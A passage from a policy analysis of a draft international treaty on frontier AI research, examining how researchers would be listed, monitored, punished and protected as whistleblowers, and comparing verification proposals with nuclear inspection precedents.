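The monitoring might not need to cover everybody. The notes suggest that there are few enough top researchers for states to track "a significant fraction" of them, which implies a partial list. Such a list could deter a state from cheating if the state did not know who was on it. It would be much less useful if the state had compiled the list itself, because it could staff its project with the people it had left off.

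The division might never adopt employment monitoring, since it is only one of the things the mechanisms "could include". But if it did, somebody would have to identify individuals.

Scher and colleagues seem to expect a list of researchers, because they include "tracking researchers" among the parts of the agreement that an authoritarian government could misuse.

Scher said in his talk that this approach depends on humans still doing most of the research. If AI systems did it instead, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was running those systems to develop better AI, and a list of researchers would be of little help.

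### Who would hold the names, and who would see them?

The draft would permit any of several bodies to keep a list of researchers. The domestic agency is the most natural choice, because it would already have to know the researchers in its country. The Research Controls division could also keep a list, using information from states. American and Chinese intelligence services could each compile their own, starting from the contributor lists that many companies publish with their models.

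Who holds the list matters because Article X would require the CTB to give the United States and China all the information it "receives or generates", including declarations, registers and monitoring data. The CTB could not filter or withhold any of it, so both countries would receive every name if the Research Controls division held the list. Article X would not apply to a list that a domestic agency kept to itself.

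Article IX's promise of confidentiality would offer researchers limited protection. The reports it covers, which go to the Executive Council, could leave out names, but the two governments on that council would still be entitled to the underlying data. Researchers' details would be safest from the countries with the least power under the agreement. Article X would also give those countries less access to information about American and Chinese researchers in return.

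The CTB would probably learn some researchers' names even without employment monitoring. States would have to make Controlled Research available for review, and research papers usually name their authors. Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the CTB would receive the code and data and could ask for any other documents about the run, which might show who was working on it. Over several years, its staff could compile a partial list from files collected for other purposes.

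### The early stages

In Appendix C, Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path, not a recommended one, by which the United States and China might work up to the full agreement. None of its stages includes a personnel declaration. In Stage One, the two countries would track "AI hardware, chips, and AI research" and make limited declarations of the data. A government could interpret research tracking to include researchers, but the appendix does not require names or numbers of staff.

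In Stage Two, the two powers would confidentially tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems, including their purposes, capabilities, hardware, and data centre locations. They would also give notice of major training runs. Other countries could voluntarily report how many data centres and large models they have. Article IX would be negotiated only in Stage Three and would take effect in Stage Four.

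This order could make it harder to establish where researchers worked before the agreement. Scher warned in his talk that governments might use the time before monitoring began to set aside some chips and recruit top scientists for a secret project. The draft partly addresses this problem for chips by having states start tracking large clusters before the agreement took effect, so that they had something to compare with the first register. It proposes no similar record for researchers.

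## What would individual researchers have to do, and what would protect them?

Like most treaties, the MIRI draft would place obligations on states, not directly on researchers. Each state would then have to pass laws for the people in its territory. Researchers' duties would come from those laws, so they could differ considerably between countries.

### From the treaty to the criminal law

Under Article VIII, each state "prohibits and prevents" Banned Research by any entity within its jurisdiction. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses the same two verbs for nuclear explosions, according to Open Nuclear Network (2024). New Zealand's law on that treaty, the *Nuclear-Test-Ban Act 1999*, shows how such a treaty can lead to penalties for individuals. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly makes a materially false statement in certain documents under the act faces up to a year in prison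 or a fine of up to $100,000.

Article IX(1)(b) of the MIRI draft would require each state to penalise researchers and organisations that conduct Restricted Research, and to change its statutes if necessary. The penalties would have to be proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter. The article sets no minimum or maximum, so one state might impose a fine and another ten years in prison for the same violation, and both could claim to comply.

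In their notes, Scher and colleagues say penalties may need to be severe, citing the fines and prison terms for unauthorised disclosures in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers prison sentences plausible. He guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. The MIRI draft puts the number of researchers at top AI companies at around 5,000, so the equivalent of 50 to 500 of them would continue. Scher calls his figure speculative. It also combines the effects of punishment, stigma and lost investment, so a legislature can't use it to work out how long a sentence needs to be.

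It is less clear which acts a state would have to punish. Article VIII(4) bars states from assisting Banned Research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. A lecturer at a state university arguably teaches on the state's behalf, but one at a private university does not. According to the notes, the paragraph would make each state responsible for "prohibiting and preventing the individual activities", which suggests that Scher and colleagues want it to cover both lecturers. But the penalty clause mentions only people who conduct research, so a government would have to decide for itself whether to prosecute someone who taught a banned method but never used it.

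The penalty clause is also too broad. It covers Restricted Research, which includes the Controlled Research that Article VIII allows under monitoring. Read literally, it would require states to punish permitted work. Scher's 2026 paper uses "restricted research" to mean only the banned kind, and the drafters probably meant the same here.

Researchers would also have to keep up with changes to the ban. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the CTB could change the boundaries of Restricted Research immediately, and the change could stand for 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. An experiment could therefore become illegal from one day to the next. The draft does not give researchers a grace period or rule out punishment for work done before the change, although many national constitutions would rule out such punishment. Researchers could ask the CTB's Research Controls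 division where the boundary lies, but the draft would not protect someone who relied on the answer from prosecution at home.

### The footnote on crimes against humanity

A footnote that appears in both the MIRI draft and the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty suggests a much heavier sanction. It says states "may wish to explore" extending the concept of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". The footnote cites the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court but dates it to 1988 instead of 1998.

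The court can try individuals, so this crime would be an exception to the rule that only national law applies directly to researchers. But the suggestion is not part of any article, and states could accept the whole agreement without creating the crime. To create it, they would have to change the Rome Statute or write a new treaty, and neither the United States nor China belongs to the court. The proposed wording would also be difficult to apply, because a researcher who sincerely expected superintelligence to benefit everyone could deny having acted at humanity's expense.

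### Duties and burdens

The table separates what the MIRI draft would require of states from what it would leave open for the researcher.

| Matter | What the MIRI draft provides | The researcher's position |
|---|---|---|
| Banned Research | States must prohibit, prevent and punish it | She must not do it |
| Controlled Research | States must monitor it and make it available for review | She must accept review if she wants to do the work |
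| Accidental discoveries | States must set up a secure way to report them | No stated duty to report; national law could add one |
| Interviews | The Research Controls division could adopt them | Not stated whether she could refuse |
| Employment monitoring | The division could adopt it | Not stated whether she could object, or when it would end |
| New job or country | No restriction | Free to move, but monitoring could continue |

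Suppose a researcher at the invented laboratory is training a model to predict the shapes of proteins, which is permitted, and accidentally finds a method that would make general-purpose models ten times cheaper to train. If she reports it, she tells the authorities that she has produced a restricted result, and the draft gives her no immunity from punishment. It also refers to "containment" of the discovery without explaining what that would mean for her own use of it. Scher and colleagues cite the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the government can forbid inventors to disclose or use their inventions. With those risks and no stated reward, she might well keep quiet. The reporting duty in Miotti's treaty, if it applies to individuals, carries no immunity either.

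Interviews are more difficult because the interviewer would be asking about a possible crime. Scher says their purpose would be to find out whether researchers had done restricted work after the ban began. The MIRI draft does not specify whether a researcher could bring a lawyer, refuse to attend or decline to answer a question that might incriminate her. It also does not prevent her own government's observers from passing her answers to a prosecutor.

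National law might fill some of these gaps. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. Scher and colleagues mention the amendment only because it entitles owners to compensation if the government takes their chips.

A government might still press its researchers to cooperate, because states would have to assist with any mechanism that the division adopted. If a researcher's silence looked like obstruction, her government could face the remedies in Article XI, which apply to states, not individuals. These remedies include extra monitoring, giving up AI hardware and sanctions.

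Scher's 2026 paper catalogues 28 mechanisms, some of which would demand more of individuals than the three examples in the MIRI draft. Researchers might have to take polygraph tests, use work devices with monitoring software, or work in secured rooms without their phones. Investigators could search their property and computers under a warrant, or pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who accepted. Scher acknowledges that polygraphs have not been shown to be reliable for screening, but argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. A false reading could therefore lead to an investigation of an innocent researcher. He presents the catalogue as a set of options and accepts that some may prove undesirable.

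He also expects an agreement to require "high-risk" organisations and individuals to declare themselves to the verification authorities and accept monitoring. The MIRI draft has no such duty for individuals. Researchers would file these declarations instead of the state, so they would not strictly be personnel declarations, but they would give the authorities much the same list of names. Governments would presumably have to punish people who failed to declare themselves, including some who had never done banned research.

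Leaving the field might not end the monitoring. The employment clause has no time limit and covers anyone who "previously worked" on restricted topics, so someone who trained models for two years in her twenties and then became a schoolteacher could still be covered at 60. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. A secret programme would have to recruit from somewhere, which is a reason to watch people who have changed jobs, but the draft does not explain why this would justify lifelong monitoring of someone whose skills were decades out of date.

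Researchers could still legally emigrate under the draft, although other rules could limit what they did after arriving. The notes mention American export controls, which require an organisation to get a licence before sharing controlled technology with a foreign person, even inside the United States. If a government used such controls to enforce the research restrictions, a foreign engineer at the invented laboratory could lose access to a project while her American colleagues kept working on it.

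The draft would not guarantee researchers any help if the ban ended their careers. Its notes acknowledge that some experts could become unemployed and suggest incentives alongside the penalties, but no article would require states to offer retraining or pay. An appendix does propose help for chip owners, with governments buying their chips or subsidising their electricity.

### What Article X would protect

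Article X(2) deals with whistleblowers in much more detail. It would cover anyone who, in good faith, gives a state or the coalition credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, or about another activity that seriously risks human extinction. Employees, contractors, officials and suppliers could all qualify.

States would have to prevent retaliation, which under the article includes dismissal, blacklisting, lawsuits, visa cancellation and imprisonment. Non-disclosure agreements would be void if they limited a protected report. The CTB would run confidential channels that allow anonymous reports, and could reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. States would also have to offer asylum or humanitarian protection, provide travel documents and coordinate safe transit.

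Family members and close associates would have the same protection from retaliation if they helped the whistleblower or were at risk because of the report. The asylum clause mentions only families, so an unmarried partner might be formally protected from dismissal but have no clear right to leave with the whistleblower.

Article X of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty contains almost the same protections. Miotti's 2023 treaty provides only for "appropriate protections". Its articles set no penalties for individuals, although each state would have to regulate developers whose work could threaten security. Researchers would face less risk of punishment under Miotti's text than under the two later drafts, but whistleblowers would have weaker protection.

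The MIRI protections are weakest when the whistleblower accuses the United States or China. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the agreement, but the Executive Council would have to establish the violation. Its decisions require consensus, so either government could apparently use its seat to block a finding against itself. In the book draft, *Article III* gives each council member one vote and requires only a majority for most decisions, so the other members could outvote a government that had punished a whistleblower. Neither draft would give the whistleblower a way to claim compensation or get her job back, so she would have to seek those under national law.

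A conflict between two clauses adds to the risk. Article X(2) would protect the whistleblower's identity, but Article X(4) would entitle the US and Chinese governments to everything the CTB receives. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project, the CTB would have to decide which clause to follow. The drafters could resolve this by making X(4) subject to X(2). As the text stands, the engineer's safest choice would be to report anonymously, but he would have to give his name to apply for asylum.

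The article also leaves unclear whether it would protect a whistleblower who had taken part in the violation. It prohibits "civil or criminal actions" in retaliation, but a prosecutor could argue that the charges were for the banned research and not for reporting it. The people who know most about a secret training run are usually those who worked on it, so a state that wanted them to come forward would need a clear rule on immunity.

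Scher and colleagues think states may also need to amend or supplement the 1951 Refugee Convention, which protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, so that it covers AI whistleblowers seeking asylum. They point to earlier American laws as precedents, including one that allowed up to a hundred defectors a year to enter with their immediate families. The draft does not explain how other countries would get someone out if his government had already taken his passport, though taking it would violate the ban on restricting his movement.

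Researchers with nothing to report would have fewer protections. Articles IX and X would require some confidentiality, but neither would let a researcher see or correct her own record, or appeal if officials wrongly classified her work as high-risk.

### The civil-liberties objection

A repressive government could abuse these powers. An agency would know who the country's AI researchers were and could punish them. If interviews and employment monitoring began, officials might also learn where researchers worked and what they said in private. A government could use this information against a scientist who criticised it and claim that it was only enforcing the treaty. Even a well-meaning government would collect information about people it did not suspect of any offence.

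The ban on teaching and publishing would also restrict scientific freedom, and it is not clear how far the US government could legally go. American law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works outside government. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether this rule violates the First Amendment. The constitutionality of a similar rule for algorithms would be just as unsettled, and the rule would probably face many more challenges, since far more people work on algorithms than on bombs.

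The drafters accept much of this, and Scher warns of political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research.

Their main reply is that continuing without an agreement would be worse. If a company built a superintelligence that it could control, they argue, one to ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power. The strength of this argument depends on how likely superintelligence is and whether anyone could control it. A reader who accepts both premises could still ask whether stopping superintelligence requires monitoring individuals, or whether controls on chips would delay it long enough.

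Scher and colleagues also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people, and restricts nuclear publications. This shows that such powers are politically possible, but not that they are safe. They propose three safeguards against domestic abuse: narrow authority, multilateral controls and transparency. The articles provide only part of the first and little of the other two.

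The MIRI draft defines Restricted Research fairly narrowly. The broader definition in *If Anyone Builds It* would give a government more grounds for prosecution. The narrow definition would protect most researchers from prison, but it would not keep them out of monitoring records, because the MIRI draft extends monitoring to people in "adjacent areas" and those who worked on restricted topics when they were legal.

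Multilateral control would do little to protect researchers outside the United States and China, whose governments might have no seat on the council. For an American or Chinese researcher, the rival power might object to some abuses of the international mechanisms, but it would have little say over the researcher's domestic agency, which would impose the penalties and hold much of the information.

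The MIRI arrangement resembles a bilateral treaty in this respect. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements and finds that the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of the bilateral mechanisms, but in only 53 per cent of the multilateral ones. A treaty body or another outside organisation ran the rest. Inspectors from an independent body would have less reason to use an interview to recruit a spy, though they might still treat researchers unfairly.

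Transparency has the least support in the text. The findings on researchers would go to the Executive Council, and no article would require anyone to publish even the number of interviews or penalties. States would have to issue a public statement when they took military action or sabotaged another country's AI project, but not when they put their own scientists under surveillance. Other governments could complain on a researcher's behalf at the agreement's review conferences, held every three years.

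The drafters could borrow wording from the test-ban treaty. Its text, as published by Justice Canada, requires verification "in the least intrusive manner possible" consistent with its objectives, and allows requests only for necessary information. Scher and colleagues state a similar aim in their paper but did not write it into Article IX. The principle would be harder to apply to AI research than to nuclear tests, because seismometers can detect an explosion without collecting information about anyone, whereas an interview is intrusive by nature. It would still give a researcher's government grounds to refuse a search of her phone if checking her employer's records would be enough.

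Scher's later paper suggests more specific limits. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. Software could check work devices and computer code and show inspectors only possible violations. Neither idea is in the articles of the MIRI draft. The book's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is presented as illustrative and admits that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law", so some omissions may reflect inexperience more than a decision to leave researchers unprotected.

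The case for accepting these intrusions would also weaken if AI systems took over most AI research. Restrictions on people would then achieve far less, as *The Closing Window* points out, but would intrude on their privacy just as much. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. An agreement could therefore require governments to show every few years that monitoring individuals is still justified, but the MIRI draft would let the monitoring continue for as long as the agreement lasted.

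## How do the verification proposals use personnel?

Verification reports mostly treat researchers as witnesses who might answer an inspector's questions or come forward with evidence of a violation. Several of the proposed methods would work only if someone had first identified the relevant staff, which is a step towards a list of them even where no state has to declare one.

### Interviews during inspections

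*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. One is to inspect AI developers. An international team could interview "key personnel", audit documents and training records, and possibly review code. The interviews would be semi-structured, so inspectors would start from prepared questions and follow up on the answers.

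An inspector needs to know who the key personnel are to interview them, but she could find out after she arrives. At the invented laboratory's main office, she could ask for an organisation chart and pick a dozen team leaders from the 310 employees. But the laboratory could leave somebody off the chart, and without an earlier declaration she would have nothing to compare it with.

Wasil and colleagues point out that a state could exploit a larger gap by finishing the forbidden work in an organisation it had not registered as an AI developer. Their scheme therefore seems to assume that somebody keeps a register of organisations, though not necessarily of their staff.

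The paper also proposes encouraging whistleblowers, who could be employees, contractors or people living near a suspicious site. It classes this as a method that requires the suspected state to grant little or no access. But that state could keep its project small and secret, or block employees from contacting the verifying authority. As a remedy, the paper suggests regular in-person meetings, which would need the state's cooperation. It credits the idea to Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American research institute.

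Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic. Even assuming that a well-resourced state is cheating, they judge whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective". They see two advantages. Staff could give evidence about AI models, development practices or chip production, and governments already know how to run interviews, whereas most of the mechanisms in the report would take years to develop. The executive summary does not explain how inspectors would choose whom to interview, or how often they might expect to catch a lie.

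The UN Scientific Advisory Board's proposal would use staff as witnesses but would not count them. Under Scher's 2026 proposal, high-risk individuals would be expected to declare themselves.

### Three layers that depend on staff

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how verification would use personnel. The RAND working paper, which had not yet gone through formal peer review, covers AI development and deployment that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Organisations would declare the large clusters they owned and what they used them for, including the models, data and code, but would not have to declare their staff.

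The Verifier would then have to determine whether the declared work happened as described, whether it complied with the rules, whether the declared clusters did any other large-scale work, and whether the state has large undeclared clusters.

Baker and colleagues use "layer" to mean a set of methods that can answer all four questions. They propose three technical layers: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each of these methods is a layer by itself because an employee could in principle know the answer to any of the questions.

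The personnel layers rest on the assumption that large groups find it hard to keep a secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. The true numbers are probably higher, since the developers' credits likely leave out people such as data-centre builders and suppliers' staff. If a state hid a whole data centre, the people who knew could also include security guards, lawyers and buyers of cooling equipment.

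A rough calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that each person who knew of a violation had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. With 287 people, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.99^287 ≈ 94 per cent.

With 20 people it would be 18 per cent. Loyalty matters just as much. If a government picked its staff carefully and cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the figure for 287 people would fall to 25 per cent. These percentages are invented, and real employees influence each other, but a Verifier who knew only the size of a project would have little idea of the risk its managers were taking.

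#### Whistleblower programmes

Under the RAND scheme, a state would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the Verifier had secured, perhaps near their workplace. They would go in person because the state might be filming them or might have tampered with their computers. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by a longer or shorter stay.

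An employee might not realise that her work was part of a violation, so the programme could let her read her employer's declarations about that work. For example, an engineer who had spent March training a language model might discover that her employer had declared her cluster idle that month.

The paper describes a simple way to do this without showing the declarations to the Verifier. The employer would load them onto an ordinary computer, and representatives of both sides would supervise the employee without being able to see the screen. The Verifier could take away only a hash, a short string calculated from the files, to check that the files matched what the employer had declared elsewhere.

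Financial rewards could encourage whistleblowing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Its awards are worth 10 to 30 per cent of the fines, so the tips contributed to at least $2 billion in fines. To discourage false accusations, a programme could pay only for tips that the Verifier had confirmed independently.

This precedent is weaker than the sums suggest, because someone who reports a bank to the American government can expect that government's protection, whereas an AI researcher might be reporting her own government to a rival power. Baker and colleagues accept that rewards and offers of asylum might not overcome a major effort to divide up the work and recruit loyal staff.

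The programme would also need something close to a named list. Some companies in the AI supply chain have around 100,000 employees. Sending them all would be impractical, so someone would have to decide who was relevant. A state could leave out the people who knew most or send impostors. To detect this, the Verifier could look at publications and social media, test whether the people sent knew what their jobs required, and compare the number of staff with what is normal for such work. An impostor might also confess, although a state could reduce that risk by choosing its impostors carefully.

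Hardware security researchers are one group that the Verifier might be able to list itself, without waiting for a state to declare them. A state that wanted to defeat checks built into hardware would probably need these researchers, and there are few of them. One academic whom the RAND team interviewed put the number in the United States at 100 to 200, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200. The Verifier could identify most of the leading ones and give them a chance to report.

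#### Interviews and intelligence

Unlike whistleblowing, interviews can reveal a violation without an employee choosing to disclose it, for example when two people contradict each other about who used a cluster. The method depends on accomplices being unable to lie convincingly. Better lie detectors would make it more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

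Because a state might suspect foreign interviewers of coming to steal secrets, the RAND paper suggests a national verification office that would hire citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews. The United States and China might still insist on using their own officials, as they would under the MIRI draft.

Intelligence agencies could recruit sources, intercept communications or break into computers without the monitored state's permission or a declared list of personnel. Countries with weaker agencies could rely on stronger ones, on the theory that the United States and China have every reason to watch each other closely. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, but third countries would find it hard to check what such agencies told them.

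Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, but this is less convincing for the three that depend on people, because a single precaution would weaken all of them. If a government confined a project to a few dozen vetted and closely watched staff, there would be fewer potential whistleblowers, fewer interviewees with anything to hide and fewer people for a foreign agency to recruit.

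#### Limits on what the Verifier learns

To protect the employer's secrets, both sides would agree beforehand which questions the Verifier could ask and what an employee could report. She could describe a violation and say where to look, but she could not hand over model files, data or code outside the agreed technology. If the Verifier pressed her for trade secrets, she could tell her employer.

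When evidence was unclear, the Verifier would have to ask for an explanation first, then investigate the suspected organisation or its employees, perhaps by interviewing more of them. It would seek more intrusive measures, such as letting more people read the declarations directly, only if doubts remained. In an extreme case, it could demand that the state switch off some of its clusters during the investigation.

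### A more sceptical assessment

Harack and colleagues examine many of the same methods but expect them to be much less effective against a determined state. They consider people in three roles: staff whom a state controls, sources of information, and inspectors.

#### Controls on staff

A state could try to prove that it managed its researchers as an agreement required and that nobody else was doing the work. It might show inspectors its background checks and its rules against second jobs. It might restrict travel and outside contacts, as the Manhattan Project did, or limit which devices researchers could use. Laws could also forbid staff to share certain knowledge.

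The Verifier could read all these rules and still miss a private threat or loyalty test that changed how people behaved. The strictest controls would also restrict personal liberty in ways that liberal countries would struggle to accept.

Harack and colleagues consider whether AI systems could monitor key staff continuously and judge whether they were complying with the agreement. The Verifier would still need proof that no one else could break it. The monitoring system would also hold a detailed record of the country's most sensitive work, which would make it an extraordinary target for spies.

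A footnote in the paper concludes that monitoring relevant people is "likely infeasible" and raises the question of whether states would achieve more by putting the same effort into monitoring computers. It argues that accounting for everyone who might know a certain fact is extremely difficult, while accounting for all cutting-edge AI hardware is comparatively easy.

#### Access to witnesses

An interview can expose a violation only if the interviewee knows about it and reveals it, deliberately or by accident. An agreement could require staff to tell the truth, but a state could keep the people who knew away from inspectors and fill sensitive posts with loyal employees. Interviews could also reveal military or commercial secrets, so Harack and colleagues think states would never agree to a strong right to interview staff when the stakes were high. When the stakes were low, interviews across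 an organisation could be enough, because few governments would put that much effort into cheating.

The verification proposals also include a whistleblower scheme much like the RAND one. The state would guarantee that a designated group knew certain facts, and each member would regularly travel alone to a secure neutral building. A whistleblower and her family might receive permanent sanctuary in a third country. To protect other secrets, each person might answer only yes or no, and the answers would be combined before either side saw them.

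That last safeguard would make the evidence much less useful. If 120 researchers took part and the combined result showed one report of a violation, the Verifier would not know who had made the report, which project it concerned or whether it was true. The report could justify a wider investigation, but inspectors would start without a lead.

The state could also hide the project from the designated group or threaten members' relatives. Harack and colleagues therefore assume for the rest of their report that whistleblower systems can help in relatively open fields, such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects.

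#### People as inspectors

The proposals give much more support to sending people to inspect hardware. American and Soviet inspectors visited sensitive sites under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, after long negotiations over what they could see. An AI data centre should be easier to inspect, because an inspector would see mainly the building layout, chips and connections she came to check.

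There are too many chips for inspectors to examine them all in detail every few months. One cited estimate is that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre processors in 2023 alone. Inspectors could instead check a whole data centre once, return to parts of it after maintenance or a complaint, and make random visits, none of which would require a list of researchers.

| Method | Described by | Does it need a list of staff in advance? | A way round it |
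|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of developers | Wasil and colleagues | No, but inspectors must identify key personnel | Do the work in an unregistered organisation |
| Whistleblower visits | Baker and colleagues | In practice yes, for the relevant employees | Send the wrong people or only loyal ones |
| Interviews | Baker and colleagues | Not necessarily, but inspectors need a group to choose from | Keep witnesses away or rehearse a story |
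| National intelligence | Baker and colleagues | No, agencies could compile their own | Limit the project to a few vetted staff |
| Controls on staff | Harack and colleagues | Yes, with proof that it is complete | Run a second team in secret |
| Designated whistleblowers | Harack and colleagues | Yes, for the designated group | Hide the project from the group |
| Inspections of hardware | Harack and colleagues | No | Use undeclared chips |

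### Proving that no other team exists

Suppose the invented laboratory gives up frontier training and lets inspectors interview all 120 of its researchers, who all truthfully say they now work on permitted products. The inspectors can be fairly confident about those 120 people. But the government has hired 30 others to continue the forbidden work at a military base. If the two groups have never met, the inspectors would learn nothing about those 30 from the interviews, even if every answer was completely honest.

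Harack and colleagues doubt that a state could prove its compliance through its personnel. A state can show convincingly what a team does once it has declared that team to the Verifier, but it would find it very hard to show that it has no other teams, because it would have to account for everyone in the country with the necessary skills.

Undeclared chips pose a similar problem, but their supply is limited and sellers keep records. If a country had bought 100,000 chips and inspectors had accounted for 98,000, then 2,000 would be missing, not counting any it had smuggled in or made secretly. There are no equivalent records of the total number of researchers. Universities train more of them every year, and engineers in other fields can learn the work. Baker and colleagues similarly rate AI chips as relatively specialised and easy to see, and AI researchers as less specialised and harder to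 see.

#### What a declaration adds

Harack and colleagues value declarations because they contain specific claims that other states can contradict, and this applies to staff as well as sites. For example, if a state declared a laboratory's 120 researchers as the only people in the country with frontier training experience, an intercepted payslip for another such researcher at a military base would suggest that the declaration was incomplete.

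If the Verifier found a payslip for an employee missing from the state's declaration, the state could reply that she had joined last week or that her job fell outside the definition of a researcher. A single discrepancy would therefore justify questions but would not prove cheating. Thirty at one address would be much harder to explain. The declaration would not help the Verifier find the payslips.

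#### What personnel methods add to chip monitoring

Personnel methods can also help when each is unreliable by itself. Harack and colleagues point out that if a state has to defeat two independent checks, its chance of success is the product of its chances against each. Suppose that it had a 20 per cent chance of evading chip monitoring and a 50 per cent chance of keeping its staff quiet. Its chance of doing both would be

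0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 per cent.

Interviews that failed half the time would still halve a state's chance of escaping detection, from 20 to 10 per cent, if they failed independently of the checks on chips. But if the same secret base hid the chips and isolated the staff, a state that evaded the chip checks would probably evade the interviews too. In the worst case, the interviews would add nothing and the chance would stay at 20 per cent.

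Baker and colleagues give a reason to expect the checks to reinforce each other. To defeat the technical layers, a state would need people to find weaknesses in the hardware, tamper with chips or alter their design, and each attempt could create more potential witnesses. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told them that a design change normally needs several approvals and would be known to many people in the company.

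This works best when the state is cheating at a declared data centre, where it has to defeat monitoring equipment already installed there. A state with unrecorded chips at a secret site might have no such equipment to defeat, but it would still need people to obtain the chips and run the site.

### How far the two reports disagree

Both reports would verify an agreement mainly by accounting for computing power. Harack and colleagues call it infeasible to monitor all the relevant people. Under the RAND scheme, only a selected group would be asked for evidence, and their answers would be used to check declarations about chips, so the two positions are compatible. Miles Brundage, who works on AI verification, is a co-author of both reports, although Harack and colleagues caution that not all of their co-authors agree with every claim.

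The proposals differ on how much a Verifier should trust witnesses from a state that badly wants to cheat, partly because their assumptions about the stakes differ. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover it. A government protecting such work would recruit carefully and refuse broad interviews.

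But the stakes can't explain everything, because Baker and colleagues also want methods that work against states determined to hide violations. They are more hopeful about cooperation. They argue that governments may see a formal whistleblower programme as more legitimate than espionage, and so may allow employees to talk privately to a Verifier. That seems plausible for a commercial laboratory, but much less so for a weapons programme.

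Scale explains more of the difference. The RAND paper covers projects with thousands of chips, which now tend to involve hundreds of people. Harack and colleagues plan for a future in which better algorithms and many small data centres make large, visible projects less necessary. Witnesses would be much less useful if the same work needed only 20 people, which is why Baker and colleagues accept that their personnel layers are unlikely to be robust against small-scale deployment. They add that splitting one large project among many sites could make witnesses more useful, because it would probably need more accomplices.

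The RAND paper also rates these layers inconsistently. Its summary says that any of the six could verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully, but its tables list the effectiveness of all three personnel layers as "unclear". The rating in the tables is easier to defend, because their results would depend on the loyalty of people the suspected state had chosen. For an agreement between rivals, personnel methods seem useful as a supplement to chip monitoring but too weak to replace it.

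Personnel may matter most at the start. Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. Until then, inspectors would have to rely more on what staff told them. A state could exploit that period, but it would have had less time to separate the people who knew about a violation from those who didn't.

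Automation could later reduce the number of witnesses, although Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers, data-centre workers and those who oversee AI systems. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems used for engineering to report violations and refuse to help with them. A government would need somebody to remove that training, and that person could become a whistleblower.

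## Which nuclear precedents do the drafts rely on, and do they fit?

Scher and colleagues support the MIRI draft's provisions on researchers mainly with nuclear precedents. For interviews, they cite international inspections; for employment monitoring, a fund for former Soviet weapons scientists; and for secrecy and penalties, an American law. Harack and colleagues also use a nuclear example for interviews. These precedents often don't fully support what the drafters propose, and none required a state to tell other states who its researchers were.

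### What states tell the IAEA about research

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors used to concentrate on material that states had declared, and before 1991 they missed a secret programme in Iraq. In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model for the Additional Protocol. A state that adds the protocol to its safeguards agreement must declare more and let inspectors into more places. The IAEA calls the extra visits "complementary access", and Scher and colleagues count 144 states that allowed them as of June 2025.

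Article 2 of the IAEA's model text first requires the state to describe its research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from uranium ore to reactor fuel and waste) and say where it takes place, even if the work involves no nuclear material. This covers research that the state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that somebody carries out on its behalf. Other parts of the declaration cover certain equipment and the state's plans for the next ten years. The protocol that the UK government (2024) published also requires a description of research and its location.

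This is a facility declaration because it does not require information about individual staff. If an AI agreement copied the wording, the state hosting the hypothetical laboratory could report the main office's address and a brief description such as "research on training methods for AI models". It would not have to report that 100 of the laboratory's 120 researchers work there, or name them.

The wording would also need to change to suit AI. Private companies do most frontier research, and this clause would not require a state to report on a laboratory it neither funded nor controlled. A separate clause asks states to make reasonable efforts to report some private research, but only on a few sensitive topics, such as enrichment.

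The protocol's definition of research also leaves out theoretical and basic science. This matters little for nuclear inspections, because nobody can enrich uranium with theory alone. But an AI researcher could work out a better training algorithm on a whiteboard and run it on chips her company already owns. An AI agreement with the same exclusion could miss much of the research that the MIRI draft is meant to stop.

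### Do nuclear inspectors have a right to interview people?

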